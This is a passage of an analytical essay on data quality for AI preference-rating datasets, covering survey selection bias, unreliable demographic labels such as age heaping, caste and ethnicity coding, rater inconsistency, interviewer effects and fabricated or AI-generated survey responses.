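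The correlation ρ was 0.004 in the Indian Facebook survey and 0.008 in the American one. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that selection bias was more substantial in the United States. But ρ also falls when a smaller fraction of the population answers, even if the mix of respondents stays the same. The American survey reached about one adult in 1,000 each week, and the Indian one about one in 45,000. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that India's respondents were more typical, and India's larger error suggests they were less typical.

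### What the Facebook survey could still measure

The Facebook survey's designers agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but they disputed the conclusion, in an earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues, that its data were worth only as much as a random sample of 20 people. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied that their survey was meant to detect changes over time and differences between places, and that a random sample of 20 people couldn't possibly rank 50 states.

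They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the Facebook survey did in late March 2021, when the survey's performance was near its worst. By the summer, the sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people. The March result was poor partly because most adults weren't yet eligible and the states had similar rates, which made them hard to rank. By early May, the survey's ranking agreed closely with the official one.

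Reinhart and Tibshirani also show that the error can grow even if people's willingness to answer stays the same. In their example, half the population is twice as likely to get vaccinated as the other half and four times as likely to respond. When the vaccination rates in the two halves are 20% and 10%, the true average is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%, an error of 3 points. The error grows to 12 points when the rates reach 80% and 40%, because the true average is then 60% and the survey estimate is 72%.

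This example partly supports both sides. The survey detects a large increase but reports it as 54 points when it is really 45. Bradley and colleagues had found that both large surveys exaggerated the increase in vaccination. Yang and colleagues later measured how well the Facebook survey estimated week-to-week changes. Its median effective sample size for these was about 10,000 in the United States and 1,900 in India, far larger than 15 and two. A developer could therefore trust a change in raters' preferences between two waves more than the level in either wave, provided that the same kinds of people answer both times.

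Another objection is that Meng's formula assumes accurate answers. When researchers calculate ρ from the total error, it reflects false or mistaken replies as well as who took part. The Axios–Ipsos poll asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" as a possible answer. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that this may have put less pressure on unvaccinated people than a direct question. If so, some of the small poll's advantage came from its wording rather than better recruitment.

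### Errors that only an official count could reveal

None of this would have been known without the official vaccination counts, which Bradley and colleagues call "a rare external benchmark". Those counts also had errors, so the researchers repeated their calculations assuming the counts were 5% or 10% too high or too low, and their main conclusions held. In India, calculating a vaccination rate also requires the number of adults, which nobody had counted since 2011. But the Facebook survey's average estimate was 71% and the official rate was 35%, so the adult population would have to be half the accepted figure to explain the difference.

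Good official records have exposed similar errors elsewhere. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and 24 of the surveys overestimated vaccination by more than chance could explain.

Developers can't check raters' preferences against official figures, because no government records which chatbot responses its citizens prefer. They can compare raters' ages, schooling and home regions with a census, but CVoter's sample passed that kind of test and its estimates were still 14 points too high.

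## How reliable are the demographic labels?

Quotas and weights work only if respondents' labels are correct and mean the same thing as the census categories. A farmer may not know her exact age, or whether the statistics office classes her village as rural. Her ethnic group may not appear in any recent census.

### Age

People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number. Demographers call this age heaping and measure it with Whipple's index. The UN Statistics Division uses ages 23 to 62, and its version is equivalent to:

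W = 500 × (people who report 25, 30, 35 … or 60) / (people who report any age from 23 to 62)

Eight of those 40 ages end in 0 or 5, so without heaping, about a fifth of people should report one of them, and the index is 100. If everyone reports an age ending in 0 or 5, the index is 500.

*Age Heaping in CATI Surveys in Kenya and Nigeria* (Lau, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a slightly modified index of age heaping was above 100 in all eight national telephone surveys it covered, and higher in Kenya than in Nigeria. In one Kenyan survey, 6.7% of respondents said they were 35, but only 1.9% said 34 and 4.4% said 36. Respondents in that survey were nearly seven times as likely to say 60 as 61.

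The usual explanation for round ages is that many people have no record of their birth. Lau and colleagues cite a 2017 study that put birth certificate coverage in Eastern and Southern Africa at only 18%. In Kenya, respondents with less schooling gave more round ages, which fits this explanation, but in Nigeria schooling made no difference.

Interviewers also affect how many round ages are recorded. In Nigeria, the age-heaping index was 159 when a woman interviewed a woman and 122 when a man interviewed a man. Experienced interviewers recorded fewer round ages, and some call centres recorded more round ages than others despite using the same procedures. In Kenya, heaping increased after the third week, perhaps because the interviewers were tired. Still, most of the variation was between respondents, and only about a tenth was between interviewers. Lau and colleagues suggest testing a question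 about year of birth instead of age.

An index of 159 means that about a third of respondents gave a round age, so roughly one in six people with other ages must have rounded. Rounding does little harm if researchers use broad age bands, such as PRISM's 25–34 and 35–44. If people round to the nearest multiple of five, those aged 33 or 34 move up a band, while those aged 36 or 37 stay in theirs. About 3% of the people in each band would then belong in the one below.

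Other age errors can be larger. Reid and colleagues (2024) note in *Age reporting by and for older people in Uganda* that random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic ones can seriously bias results. They also report that age data are especially poor for older Africans. Some people may also have a reason to give a false age. *Use of the average age ratio method in analyzing age heaping* finds that age heaping in China's censuses was probably linked to rules on late marriage and retirement.

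### Town or village

Countries define "urban" very differently. Denmark counts a settlement of 200 people as urban, while Nigeria's threshold is 20,000. India's 2011 census counted places with a town government as urban, along with any other place that had at least 5,000 people, 400 people per square kilometre, and three quarters of its male workers outside farming. A settlement of 10,000 traders could therefore be urban in India and rural in Nigeria. A developer who compares "rural" raters from the two countries is comparing people from different kinds of places.

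A person's urban or rural label can also change without the person moving. The number of places that India's census classed as towns based on population and employment rose by about 2,500 between 2001 and 2011. Villages that have grown into towns since 2011 are still listed as villages in the published tables.

The demographic questions that Kirk and colleagues list for PRISM cover neither urban or rural residence nor income.

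### Work, income and schooling

PRISM groups people as working full-time or part-time, unemployed, retired, students or homemakers. Awa, the imaginary farmer, grows maize on her family's land, sells some of it and trades at a market in the dry season. She could reasonably choose full-time work, part-time work or homemaker. Labour statisticians have also changed how they classify people like her, and under an international standard they adopted in 2013, someone who farms mainly to feed her own household no longer counts as employed.

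A dataset with a single employment question can't reproduce the categories of a more detailed census. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) reports that India's new questionnaire asks whether people worked at any time in the past year, then asks about their occupation, industry and class of worker.

Income is even harder to report. Suppose Awa's family harvests 1,500 kilograms of maize worth $450, eats 900 kilograms and sells the rest for $180. Her family's income from maize is $180 if she counts only cash and $450 if she includes what they ate. If the survey asks about last month, the answer may be zero. The telephone surveys in Kenya and Nigeria set quotas by what people owned instead of what they earned. Possessions are easier to report, but the same possessions don't indicate the same wealth everywhere. For example, a family may be able to afford a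 refrigerator but not own one because their village has no electricity.

The same school qualification can take a different number of years in different countries. Primary school lasted eight years for most of today's Kenyan adults and lasts six in Nigeria. PRISM can therefore place a Kenyan who left school after eight years in "Completed Primary School" and a Nigerian who did the same in "Some Secondary". Gallup's three broad groups avoid this problem by putting both in the lowest one. Neither scheme has an obvious place for someone who spent ten years at a Quranic school.

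### Religion and ethnicity where the census doesn't ask

Lebanon last held a census in 1932, under French rule. Its leaders later divided political offices among religious communities, partly on the basis of that count. Until 1989, the rules gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five that Muslims had, but the split is now equal. A new census could show that some communities have more power than their numbers justify, so many politicians have had little reason to want one, even in peacetime. The civil registry does record sect, but it usually uses the father's, so it may list an atheist as a Maronite Christian.

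Nigeria still holds censuses but stopped asking about religion and ethnicity. WWRN's *Nigeria excludes tribe, religion from census* reports that the military ruler Ibrahim Babangida removed both questions from the 1991 census. The 2006 census also omitted them. The head of the population commission said the reasons were political, according to WWRN's *Why Ethnicity, Religion Are Excluded From Census Questionnaire*. Reuters' *Nigeria's perilous census hits early snags* reports that the organisers hoped to avoid fighting over the results.

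Leaving the questions out may have made the 1991 count more credible, but it didn't prevent the dispute over the 2006 results, since money and seats still depended on each state's total. It also didn't end suspicion about religion. Aduge-Ani reports in *2023 Census Will Not Ask Questions On Religion, Ethnicity* that a WhatsApp message claimed the form for the planned 2023 census would divide Muslims into sects but leave Christians as one group, to make Muslims look few. The commission replied that the form had no question on religion.

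Developers have no recent official figures for weighting Nigerian raters by religion or ethnicity, because the last published census to ask about either was in 1963. In 2006 Reuters described the population as split about equally between Muslims and Christians, which may well be right but was an estimate.

Surveys can only partly make up for weak population statistics. In the unweighted sample from the *African Peer Review Mechanism Survey(APRM)-2006* (2010), by Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, 51.4% of 19,480 cases were Christian and 44.5% were Muslim. If the survey included too few people from the mainly Muslim north, it would understate the Muslim share, and correcting for that requires population figures for the northern states, which are disputed.

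### India's caste question

British officials in India asked about caste in every census from 1872 to 1931. Chandramouli (2026), who ran India's 2011 census, explains in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* that they recorded and ranked thousands of communities, often turning fluid identities into rigid categories, and that this encouraged groups to compete for status. Chandramouli writes that independent India deliberately broke with the practice. From 1951 the census separately counted only the Scheduled Castes, whom others had treated as "untouchable", and the Scheduled Tribes. Estimates for the Other Backward Classes, a further set of disadvantaged groups, still rely on the 1931 census.

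Ranking castes gave people a reason to claim a higher one. Reserved university places and government jobs now give some people a reason to claim a disadvantaged caste, while others may hide a low-status caste from strangers because they fear discrimination. The motive to claim a disadvantaged caste should be weaker among raters, because rating chatbot responses doesn't lead to a reserved job. They may still misstate their identity for other reasons, such as to qualify for paid work.

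In 2011 India's government ran a separate caste survey without a list of castes to choose from. The survey produced more than 4.6 million different caste names, according to a 2021 government statement to the Supreme Court described in Prokerala's *SECC 2011 caste data unreliable, several entries had numbers, symbols* (2026). In the state of Maharashtra, it recorded 428,677 castes, while the official lists of disadvantaged castes and tribes there had 494 entries. Interviewers spelled the name of Kerala's Mappila community 40 ways, and each spelling became a separate caste. Some interviewers wrote numbers or symbols instead of names.

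The government was resisting a request to release the data, so it had a reason to emphasise the faults. The number of caste names also doesn't show how many people's answers were unusable. More than 99% of the castes recorded in Maharashtra had fewer than 100 members. If they averaged five members each, they would account for about 2 million of the state's 103 million people. The 11.7 million people recorded as having no caste may be a bigger problem, because the label doesn't show why they were recorded that way.

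India's current census again asks everyone about caste. Jagran's *Census 2027* (2026) explains that the online form lists options for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, but everyone else must type in a caste name. In *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors* (Nair, 2026), J. K. Bajaj, a member of a government commission on the Other Backward Classes, predicts another unusable result. Bajaj points out that one caste can have several names, and that a name such as Modi or Bhandari can belong to different communities in different regions.

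Bajaj may be too pessimistic about software, which can group similar spellings and use a person's district to distinguish communities with the same name. But he also says census officials have no legal authority to merge separate entries, and if he is right, better software won't solve the problem.

Even with a perfect record of people's castes, we couldn't tell who belongs to the Other Backward Classes. Sharma (2026) explains in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027* that this is a policy category, not a caste, and that it has separate central and state lists. Scheduled Caste status also depends on religion. Only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can have it, so two cousins from the same community can have different official labels if one is Christian.

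Census workers began visiting homes in four states on 1 December 2026, and most of India will follow from 25 January 2027, according to Prokerala's *Census 2027* (2026). Until the results come out, developers have no recent official caste shares to compare with those of their raters.

### How PRISM coded ethnicity

PRISM's participants described their ethnicity in their own words and gave 264 different answers. Kirk and colleagues first used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to sort these answers into groups for analysis, but found errors. For example, the model classified "american" as "White".

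Two researchers then independently checked the model's choices. When an answer was unclear, they looked at whether the participant had given the recruitment platform an ethnicity, and if not, they used "Prefer not to say". They agreed on 94% of cases and settled the other 20 by discussion. This agreement means the coding was consistent, but it could still be wrong where both researchers misunderstood the same answer.

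This procedure gave "Prefer not to say" two meanings. Some of the 86 people in that group may have given their ethnicity, but in words that the researchers couldn't classify. In some analyses, the group "Other" combines Indigenous people with people who identify as Arab or Middle Eastern. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a group has little real-world meaning.

The researchers made a similar choice about religion. When participants identified with a religion's culture but didn't believe in it, the researchers generally assigned them to that religion. This works better for studying communities than for studying belief.

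Categories that are useful in one country can hide important differences in another. "Black / African" distinguishes a minority in Britain or the United States, but in Nigeria it would include nearly everyone, whether Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. Suppose two Nigerian groups are the same size, and 70% of one and 30% of the other prefer a certain response. A dataset that combines them will show an even split, and a developer may conclude that ethnicity doesn't matter in Nigeria.

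The participants' own answers may not restore this detail. PRISM's Nigerian-born participants all lived abroad, where someone who would say "Yoruba" in Nigeria may find it more natural to write "Black" or "African".

Kirk and colleagues published the participants' original answers alongside the groups, so other researchers can sort the answers differently. But the existing groups are easier to reuse. *PRISM-X* lists them under "Self-Reported Ethnicity", although the researchers chose the groups and sorted the participants' own words into them.

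### What mislabelling does to a comparison

Suppose a dataset divides people into two groups, A and B. Of the people with the label A, a share a really belong to group A. Of those with the label B, a share b really belong to group B. If true approval of some policy is m_A in group A and m_B in group B, average approval among people with the label A is

a × m_A + (1 − a) × m_B

and among people with the label B it is

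b × m_B + (1 − b) × m_A

Subtracting one from the other gives

observed gap = (a + b − 1) × (m_A − m_B)

If 80% of the labels in each group are correct, the multiplier is 0.6, and a true gap of 20 points appears as 12. If only half are correct, the gap disappears. As with a wrong population share, a larger sample doesn't correct this error.

By this formula, rounded ages have little effect. If 3% of the people in an age band belong in the band below, a 20-point gap between the two bands shrinks by less than a point.

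The formula assumes that mislabelled members of a group have the same views, on average, as correctly labelled members. This may not be true of ethnicity or caste, where some people may identify with another group because they share its outlook. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 members, 20 of whom are labelled as the other group, and true approval is 60% in A and 40% in B. If the 20 mislabelled members of A approve at a rate of 40%, the other 80 must approve at a rate of 65% for the group to average 60%. Likewise, if the 20 mislabelled members of B approve at a rate of 60%, the other 80 must approve at a rate of 35%. Approval is then 64% among people labelled A and 36% among people labelled B, so the measured gap is 28 points when the true gap is 20.

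Fear can have the opposite effect. Suppose the people who hide their membership are those who hold their group's typical views most strongly, so that 80% of the mislabelled members of A approve, compared with 20% of those of B. Among correctly labelled members, the approval rates are then 55% in A and 45% in B. Approval is 48% among people labelled A and 52% among people labelled B, so B appears to approve more than A when the reverse is true.

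If a developer knew a and b and could rule out such patterns, they could recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by a + b − 1. These examples are only calculations. PRISM's 94% agreement between researchers isn't an estimate of a or b, because it doesn't measure whether the labels were correct.

### When self-description is enough

Kirk and colleagues asked participants to describe their own ethnicity because no preset list could cover how people identify themselves around the world. For some purposes, a person's own description is the right label whatever the census says. If a developer wants to adapt a chatbot to one person, or find out whether people who call themselves Hausa prefer different responses from people who call themselves Igbo, an official category wouldn't be more accurate. The colonial history of India's caste categories is also a good reason not to assume that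 official categories reflect people's true identities.

Quotas and weights also require a count of how many people in the population would describe themselves the same way. Suppose a tenth of a developer's Indian raters call themselves Dalit, a name that many people from formerly "untouchable" castes use. The developer can't use the census figure for Scheduled Castes to check whether that is too many, because the figure leaves out Christian and Muslim Dalits.

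Self-description can also be the wrong label for studying discrimination, because employers and landlords act on the caste they believe someone has. A man who says he has no caste may still be refused a flat because of his surname. A developer testing whether a model treats such people unfairly may find their surnames more useful than their own answers.

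## Can the answers be taken at face value?

Even if a survey team has found Awa, labelled her correctly and given her the right weight, her recorded answer may differ from what she thinks. The wording of a question, the answers offered and the person asking can all change an honest reply. Sometimes an interviewer or a language model has made up the reply.

### People who say yes

Agreement bias is a tendency to say yes whatever the question. Suppose 20% of people agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, and everyone else is evenly split on whether AI will be good or bad for their country. Then 60% will agree if the statement is that AI will be good, and 60% will also agree if it is that AI will be bad.

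Yes-or-no ratings of chatbot responses have the same weakness. For *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether responses were acceptable. The 107 prompts came from topics that Malaysians argue about online, such as religion, labour and the use of Malay at work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants judged each response. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses had majority support.

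Chua and colleagues conclude that a dataset that keeps only the most popular response hides a lot of agreement. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A rater who has to pick one year can't say that both are reasonable.

That may be true, but the 79% figure is weak evidence for it. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had about a 72% chance of winning a majority, and at least two of the three responses would have won one on about 80% of prompts. Yes-saying alone would give almost the same result. Participants also differed in how easily they said yes, with averages ranging from 1.33 to 2.69 accepted responses per prompt.

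Chua and colleagues checked whether the more accepting participants chose less popular responses, and found no sign of it. They would probably have found the same if participants had accepted responses at random. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, some accepted a response on speaking Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business habits, although another response was more popular.

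Paired ratings remove the temptation to say yes, but they also hide how people feel about each response. Forced choices will split about evenly either if everyone likes A and B equally or if half the country strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B. A developer who sees only the totals can't tell which is the case.

### One person, different scores

People also use rating scales differently. Suppose one rater gives response A 55 points and response B 45, while another gives A 20 and B 90. Each response has one supporter, but B has the higher average, 67.5 to 37.5, because the second rater uses more of the scale. Paired ratings avoid this problem, since they record only which response each person preferred.

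Even one person's scores can be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person had rated nearly the same exchange. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of those pairs (20%). One participant wrote "Hello" to a model three times, got the same friendly greeting back, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

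In 44 cases, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in another 14. They included in the 14 a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person rated 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.

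These numbers don't mean that most ratings are meaningless, because the 44 cases include only people who changed their scores, and four fifths of the similar pairs were consistent. The categories also depend partly on the researchers' view of what someone could have a preference about, so the researchers were always likely to put greetings in the first category.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They compared each person's ratings on three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a more technically worded version. That person may have had a firm view about sabotage but failed to recognise the second prompt as a request for it.

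The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this could come from how raters use the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will almost never give a pair of scores 15 points apart, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore leave more people who give extreme scores, whether or not their views are firmer.

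Consistent answers don't show whether raters understand the question in the same way. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both can apply their meaning consistently for years. A translated instruction can cause the same problem if the local word for "helpful" is closer to one of those meanings.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their criticism is strongest for value judgements, such as whether an answer is politically neutral. Developers are also most likely to want raters from many countries for these questions.

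### People without an opinion

The World Values Survey now asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 19,389 | 47.3% |
| Bad | 14,414 | 35.2% |
| Had not heard of AI | 4,730 | 11.5% |
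| Didn't know | 1,963 | 4.8% |
| No answer, or question not asked | 464 | 1.1% |

Among respondents with an opinion, 57% think AI is good, but the share falls to 47% when all respondents are counted. Leaving out people without an opinion can also change which countries look most favourable. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco taken together, 65.7% of those with an opinion were favourable, compared with 61.0% in a group of ten mostly richer countries that includes Sweden, Japan and the United States. But more people in the first group had not heard of AI, and counting such people in both groups lowers the figures to roughly 54% and 57%, which reverses the order.

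Even these figures depend on how each country's team translated and asked the question. The teams in Morocco and Singapore recorded nobody who had not heard of AI, which is hard to believe, especially of Morocco. Flanders and Nungsari warn that the translation or the questionnaire may be the reason. When they tried counting people who answered "don't know" as having no opinion on AI, one country's estimate changed by 32.4 percentage points.

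Paired ratings usually have no "don't know" option. If the 17.5% of people without an opinion in this survey had to choose and did so at random, the favourable share would be about 56%, close to the 57% among people with an opinion. If they all said "good" to please the interviewer, it would be 65%. Random guesses move a result towards an even split, but guesses with a common cause can change it a lot.

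Someone who has never heard of AI can still have a useful preference. Awa could compare two answers about storing maize without knowing that a machine wrote them. She would find it harder to judge two answers about AI regulation, and her choice might depend on their length or politeness.

Interviewers started work in 2024 in 16 of the countries and in 2025 in the other eight, so more people have probably heard of AI by now. Online raters have all heard of it because they rate its responses for work, so their answers can't represent the people in the third row of the table.

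### Who seems to be asking

A respondent may praise the government because she thinks it will see her answers. *‘Fear of the State’ in governance surveys?* (Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2019) tested this in eight African countries by comparing Afrobarometer, whose interviewers introduce themselves as independent, with surveys by national statistics offices. Both asked 21 similar questions about democracy, trust in institutions and corruption.

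If people feared the state, they should have been less critical of the government when speaking to official interviewers. In 173 comparisons, Afrobarometer's respondents were more critical in 76, the official surveys' respondents in 78, and there was no clear difference in 19. This is good evidence against a general fear of official interviewers. People in the official surveys also skipped fewer questions, less than 1% compared with 3.5% for Afrobarometer.

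The results for single countries are less reassuring. On simple averages, people gave more positive answers to official interviewers than to Afrobarometer's on 81% of questions in Burundi and 71% in Côte d'Ivoire, but on none in Cameroon. Cameroon's result counts strongly against the theory, because the country is no more democratic than Burundi by some measures and its two surveys were only weeks apart. In Burundi, political violence was rising during the Afrobarometer survey and had eased by the time of the official one, so the more positive answers could reflect either calmer conditions or fear.

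Calvo and colleagues write that their results reject the theory "quite definitely". That wording is fair for a bias that affects every country, but too strong for Burundi. Their research unit also gives technical support to the official surveys, so they aren't entirely neutral about which surveys people should trust.

Many respondents didn't believe that Afrobarometer was independent. Across the eight countries, 47% thought the government or a related body had sent the interviewer. The share ranged from 22% in Madagascar to 66% in Uganda. In separate earlier studies, Zimbalist and Tannenberg found that people who thought this gave more positive answers, and both interpreted it as a sign of fear.

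Calvo and colleagues point out that respondents who did not know who was asking were also more rural and less educated, had less access to the media and, in some countries, were more likely to support the ruling party. When the researchers matched them with similar respondents who did know, most of the differences in answers within countries disappeared. Some remained in the combined sample, where those who did not know still rated their trust in the president 0.21 points higher on a four-point scale. This small difference could come from fear or from something the matching missed.

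Counting comparisons also hides how large some of the differences were. In Benin, 74% of people in the official survey approved of rule by one leader, compared with 6% in Afrobarometer's. In Burundi, the figures were 81% and 12%. The official question described a leader "who does not worry about parliament or elections", while Afrobarometer asked about abolishing both so that the president could decide everything. These ideas are similar, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much between the surveys, so differences in wording, translation or the coding of answers are more likely explanations. A researcher who tested a model against "the views of Beninese people" could get opposite results depending on which survey they chose.

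Individual interviewers matter as well. If each one conducts m interviews, and a share ρ of the variation in answers comes from differences between interviewers, the design effect is about:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Afrobarometer's interviewers each speak to about 30 to 50 people. If each does 40 interviews and interviewers account for 2% of the variance in answers (ρ = 0.02), the design effect is 1.78, and 1,200 interviews give about as much precision as 674 independent ones. If ρ were 0.1, roughly what Lau and colleagues found for rounded ages in telephone surveys, that number would fall to about 245. The value may well be lower for opinions, but it is hard to measure because interviewers usually work in different places, so a difference between two interviewers may really be a difference between their districts.

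Calvo and colleagues cite research by Adida and others in which matching interviewers and respondents by ethnic group limited bias. To plan such matching, researchers need some idea of where each group lives, which Nigeria's census no longer records.

### Interviews that never happened

Interviewers sometimes fill in the answers themselves. Survey firms in poorer countries often pay interviewers for each completed interview, which creates the same kind of incentive as paying clinics for reported vaccinations or schools for reported pupils. Long questionnaires and dangerous neighbourhoods make faking answers more tempting.

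When interviews are faked, researchers seldom learn what the real answers would have been. Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *How Worried Should We Be?*, had a chance to do so in a survey of 1,500 people that they ran in Venezuela in late 2016 and early 2017, during a severe economic and political crisis. They checked recordings, locations and photographs while the survey was still going on, and cancelled and replaced more than 650 interviews because of the problems they found. They judged 460 of the cancelled interviews to be fraudulent, and could match 420 of those with real interviews of people of the same sex and age group in the same area.

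The fabricated answers were fairly realistic. The average answer differed between fake and real interviews on 13 to 55 of 113 questions, depending on how strict the statistical test was. These differences were mostly small, at 0.20 to 0.31 standard deviations. Some may have been real changes in opinion, since the replacement interviews took place 39 days later on average. Leaving the fake interviews in the full survey noticeably changed at most 13% of the averages, and relationships between answers mostly stayed the same. A comparison with 2014 would have been wrong on seven of 49 questions.

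Venezuela was an extreme case. In the same round of surveys across the Americas, about 2% of interviews were fake. At that rate, fake answers that differ from real ones by 0.3 standard deviations would move an average by only 0.006 standard deviations.

Fake answers could damage preference data more than these results suggest. On 82% of the questions, the fake answers varied less than the real ones, so a dataset with many fakes will have too few unusual opinions. Invented preferences may also be further from the truth than invented survey answers, though nobody has tested this. Interviewers can invent plausible answers about the president because they have heard hundreds of real ones, but they have much less experience of what farmers think of two chatbot responses.

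### Copied interviews, or people who agree?

Another way to fake a survey is to copy real interviews and change a few answers. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, proposed a test for this. For each respondent, they found the other person in the survey with the most similar answers. They considered a survey likely to contain copies if more than 5% of respondents matched someone else on over 85% of the questions.

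Kuriakose and Robbins tested 1,008 national surveys from 154 countries or territories, with more than 1.2 million interviews, and nearly one in five surveys failed. *Can you trust international surveys* (2016) lists Afrobarometer and Pew Global Attitudes among the sources of these surveys. Durmus and colleagues later tested a language model against the Pew series, so the dispute also matters for AI research.

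Kuriakose and Robbins based the 85% limit partly on simulations of people answering 100 yes-or-no questions. Each simulated person's closest match gave the same answer to 66% of the questions on average, and never to more than 85%. Pew's reply, *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016), argues that the simulations were unrealistic because they seem to have assumed that people were evenly split on every question.

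If people are evenly split on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, two strangers will give the same answer to about 50 of them. If 90% of people give the same answer to each question, two strangers will agree on about 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and nearly one pair in five will agree on more than 85 by chance. In a survey of 1,000 people, almost everyone will then have at least one such match without any fraud.

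Simmons and colleagues found that close matches also become more common with fewer questions, fewer possible answers or more respondents. The test flagged some good American telephone surveys in which nobody suspected fraud. Kuriakose and Robbins had found almost no close matches in two respected American studies, but they used only versions with at least 100 questions.

Pew had its own surveys to defend. Its president's response, *Data Quality Deserves an Honest Discussion* (Dimock, 2016), accepts that fraud is always possible. In Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), Robbins also defended the test as a way to find a kind of fraud that he and Kuriakose suspected many people were missing.

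Pew has the better argument, and anyone can check its arithmetic. "One in five" isn't a reliable estimate of how many surveys contain fraud. Earlier studies that Simmons and colleagues cite rarely found more than 5% of interviews to be fake, though that is a share of interviews, not surveys. Many close matches are still a good reason to examine a survey more carefully. They could come from copying, a country where people mostly agree, or respondents who say yes to everything. The test may also miss interviews like the Venezuelan ones, which interviewers appear to have invented from scratch.

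### Paid work online

Online surveys usually have no interviewer to see who is answering. NORC, an American research organisation, reports in a review of survey fraud that fraud is particularly bad when surveys pay. The review cites case studies in which the share of usable responses fell from roughly 75% to 10% within a few years. Checks and exclusions removed about four fifths of the responses to Oyemike and colleagues' openly advertised survey of African AI users.

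Almost anyone could enter these surveys. Meta's rating project was probably safer, because a company hired its workers. But a worker with a confirmed identity can still ask a chatbot which response is better.

Some people falsely claim to live in a country because a study there is open or pays well. Developers should trust labels least from the countries with the fewest real workers, where the same number of false claims makes up a larger share of the pool. If 50 people falsely claim to live in a country with 5,000 real workers, they make up about 1% of its pool, but in a country with 50 real workers they make up half.

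According to Decision Analyst's *Fraud in Online Surveys*, checks on a respondent's location are generally reliable for countries but less so for smaller areas such as states. A developer can therefore confirm a rater's country, such as Nigeria, more easily than her state, such as Kano. A location can also be wrong because the platform's records are out of date, as some were for PRISM, and not because the rater lied.

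Shared accounts cause a different error. If a brother and sister use the same account, the dataset records the same age, sex and level of schooling for both. Yang and colleagues suspected that this had affected Facebook's survey in India. Two people on one account can also look like one person with unstable preferences, so account sharing may explain some of the inconsistency in rating data.

Language models have made false answers easier to produce. NORC cites a 2025 study by Zhang, Katoh and Pei that found a marked increase in AI-generated responses after companies released new models. An article in Quirk's, a market research magazine, cites a recent academic warning that language models can pass attention checks and give coherent answers. A company that sells fraud detection wrote the article, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the claim is plausible for the models available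 in 2026.

Suppose Kenyans are evenly split between two responses, but a language model picks the first one 90% of the time. If the model supplies a fifth of the "Kenyan" comparisons, the first response will win 58% of them. The developer will have measured a mixture of Kenyan opinion and the choices of another company's chatbot. Staff may not spot the model's answers in a quick reading, because a fluent answer with a plausible reason may look better than a real farmer's.

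### Honest people whom the filters remove

Developers need some protection against all this, but filters can also remove real people. Decision Analyst describes a common check that recognises a device by features such as its fonts and screen size. This can stop one person from answering ten times, but it can also reject the second member of a family that shares one phone.

Suppose a survey has 600 honest urban respondents and 200 honest rural ones. If 5% of the urban group and 30% of the rural group fail the fraud check because they share a device, 570 urban and 140 rural respondents remain. The rural share falls from 25% to just under 20%, and those who remain are probably better off than those removed. These rates are invented because studies of survey fraud rarely report how many honest people their filters reject.

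Other checks depend on language. One is a trap question with nonsensical answers, meant to catch people who rush. A careful person reading in a third language may fail it, while a language model will probably pass. Rejecting short or ungrammatical explanations creates a similar problem. Awa's non-standard English could count against her, although it is some evidence that a person wrote the explanation.

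Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters in PluriHarms, so removing inconsistent raters wouldn't obviously remove one group more than another. This is only a little reassuring. With 100 raters, the study could rule out large differences but not small ones, and the raters had already passed whatever checks came first.

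In the Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues selected 44 people to cover the main ethnic groups and a wide range of ages. Twenty remained after some people failed to finish, some answers failed quality checks and some records couldn't be linked. Some of the older age groups were left with only one person. The report doesn't break down the losses by cause, so the quality checks may account for only a few of them.

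### What a better census would help to catch

People would still say yes too often or change their scores even if their country had a perfect census. Most of PRISM's participants lived in countries with good statistics, and some of them gave very different ratings to the same response. Language models can also generate fake answers from Americans as easily as from Nigerians.

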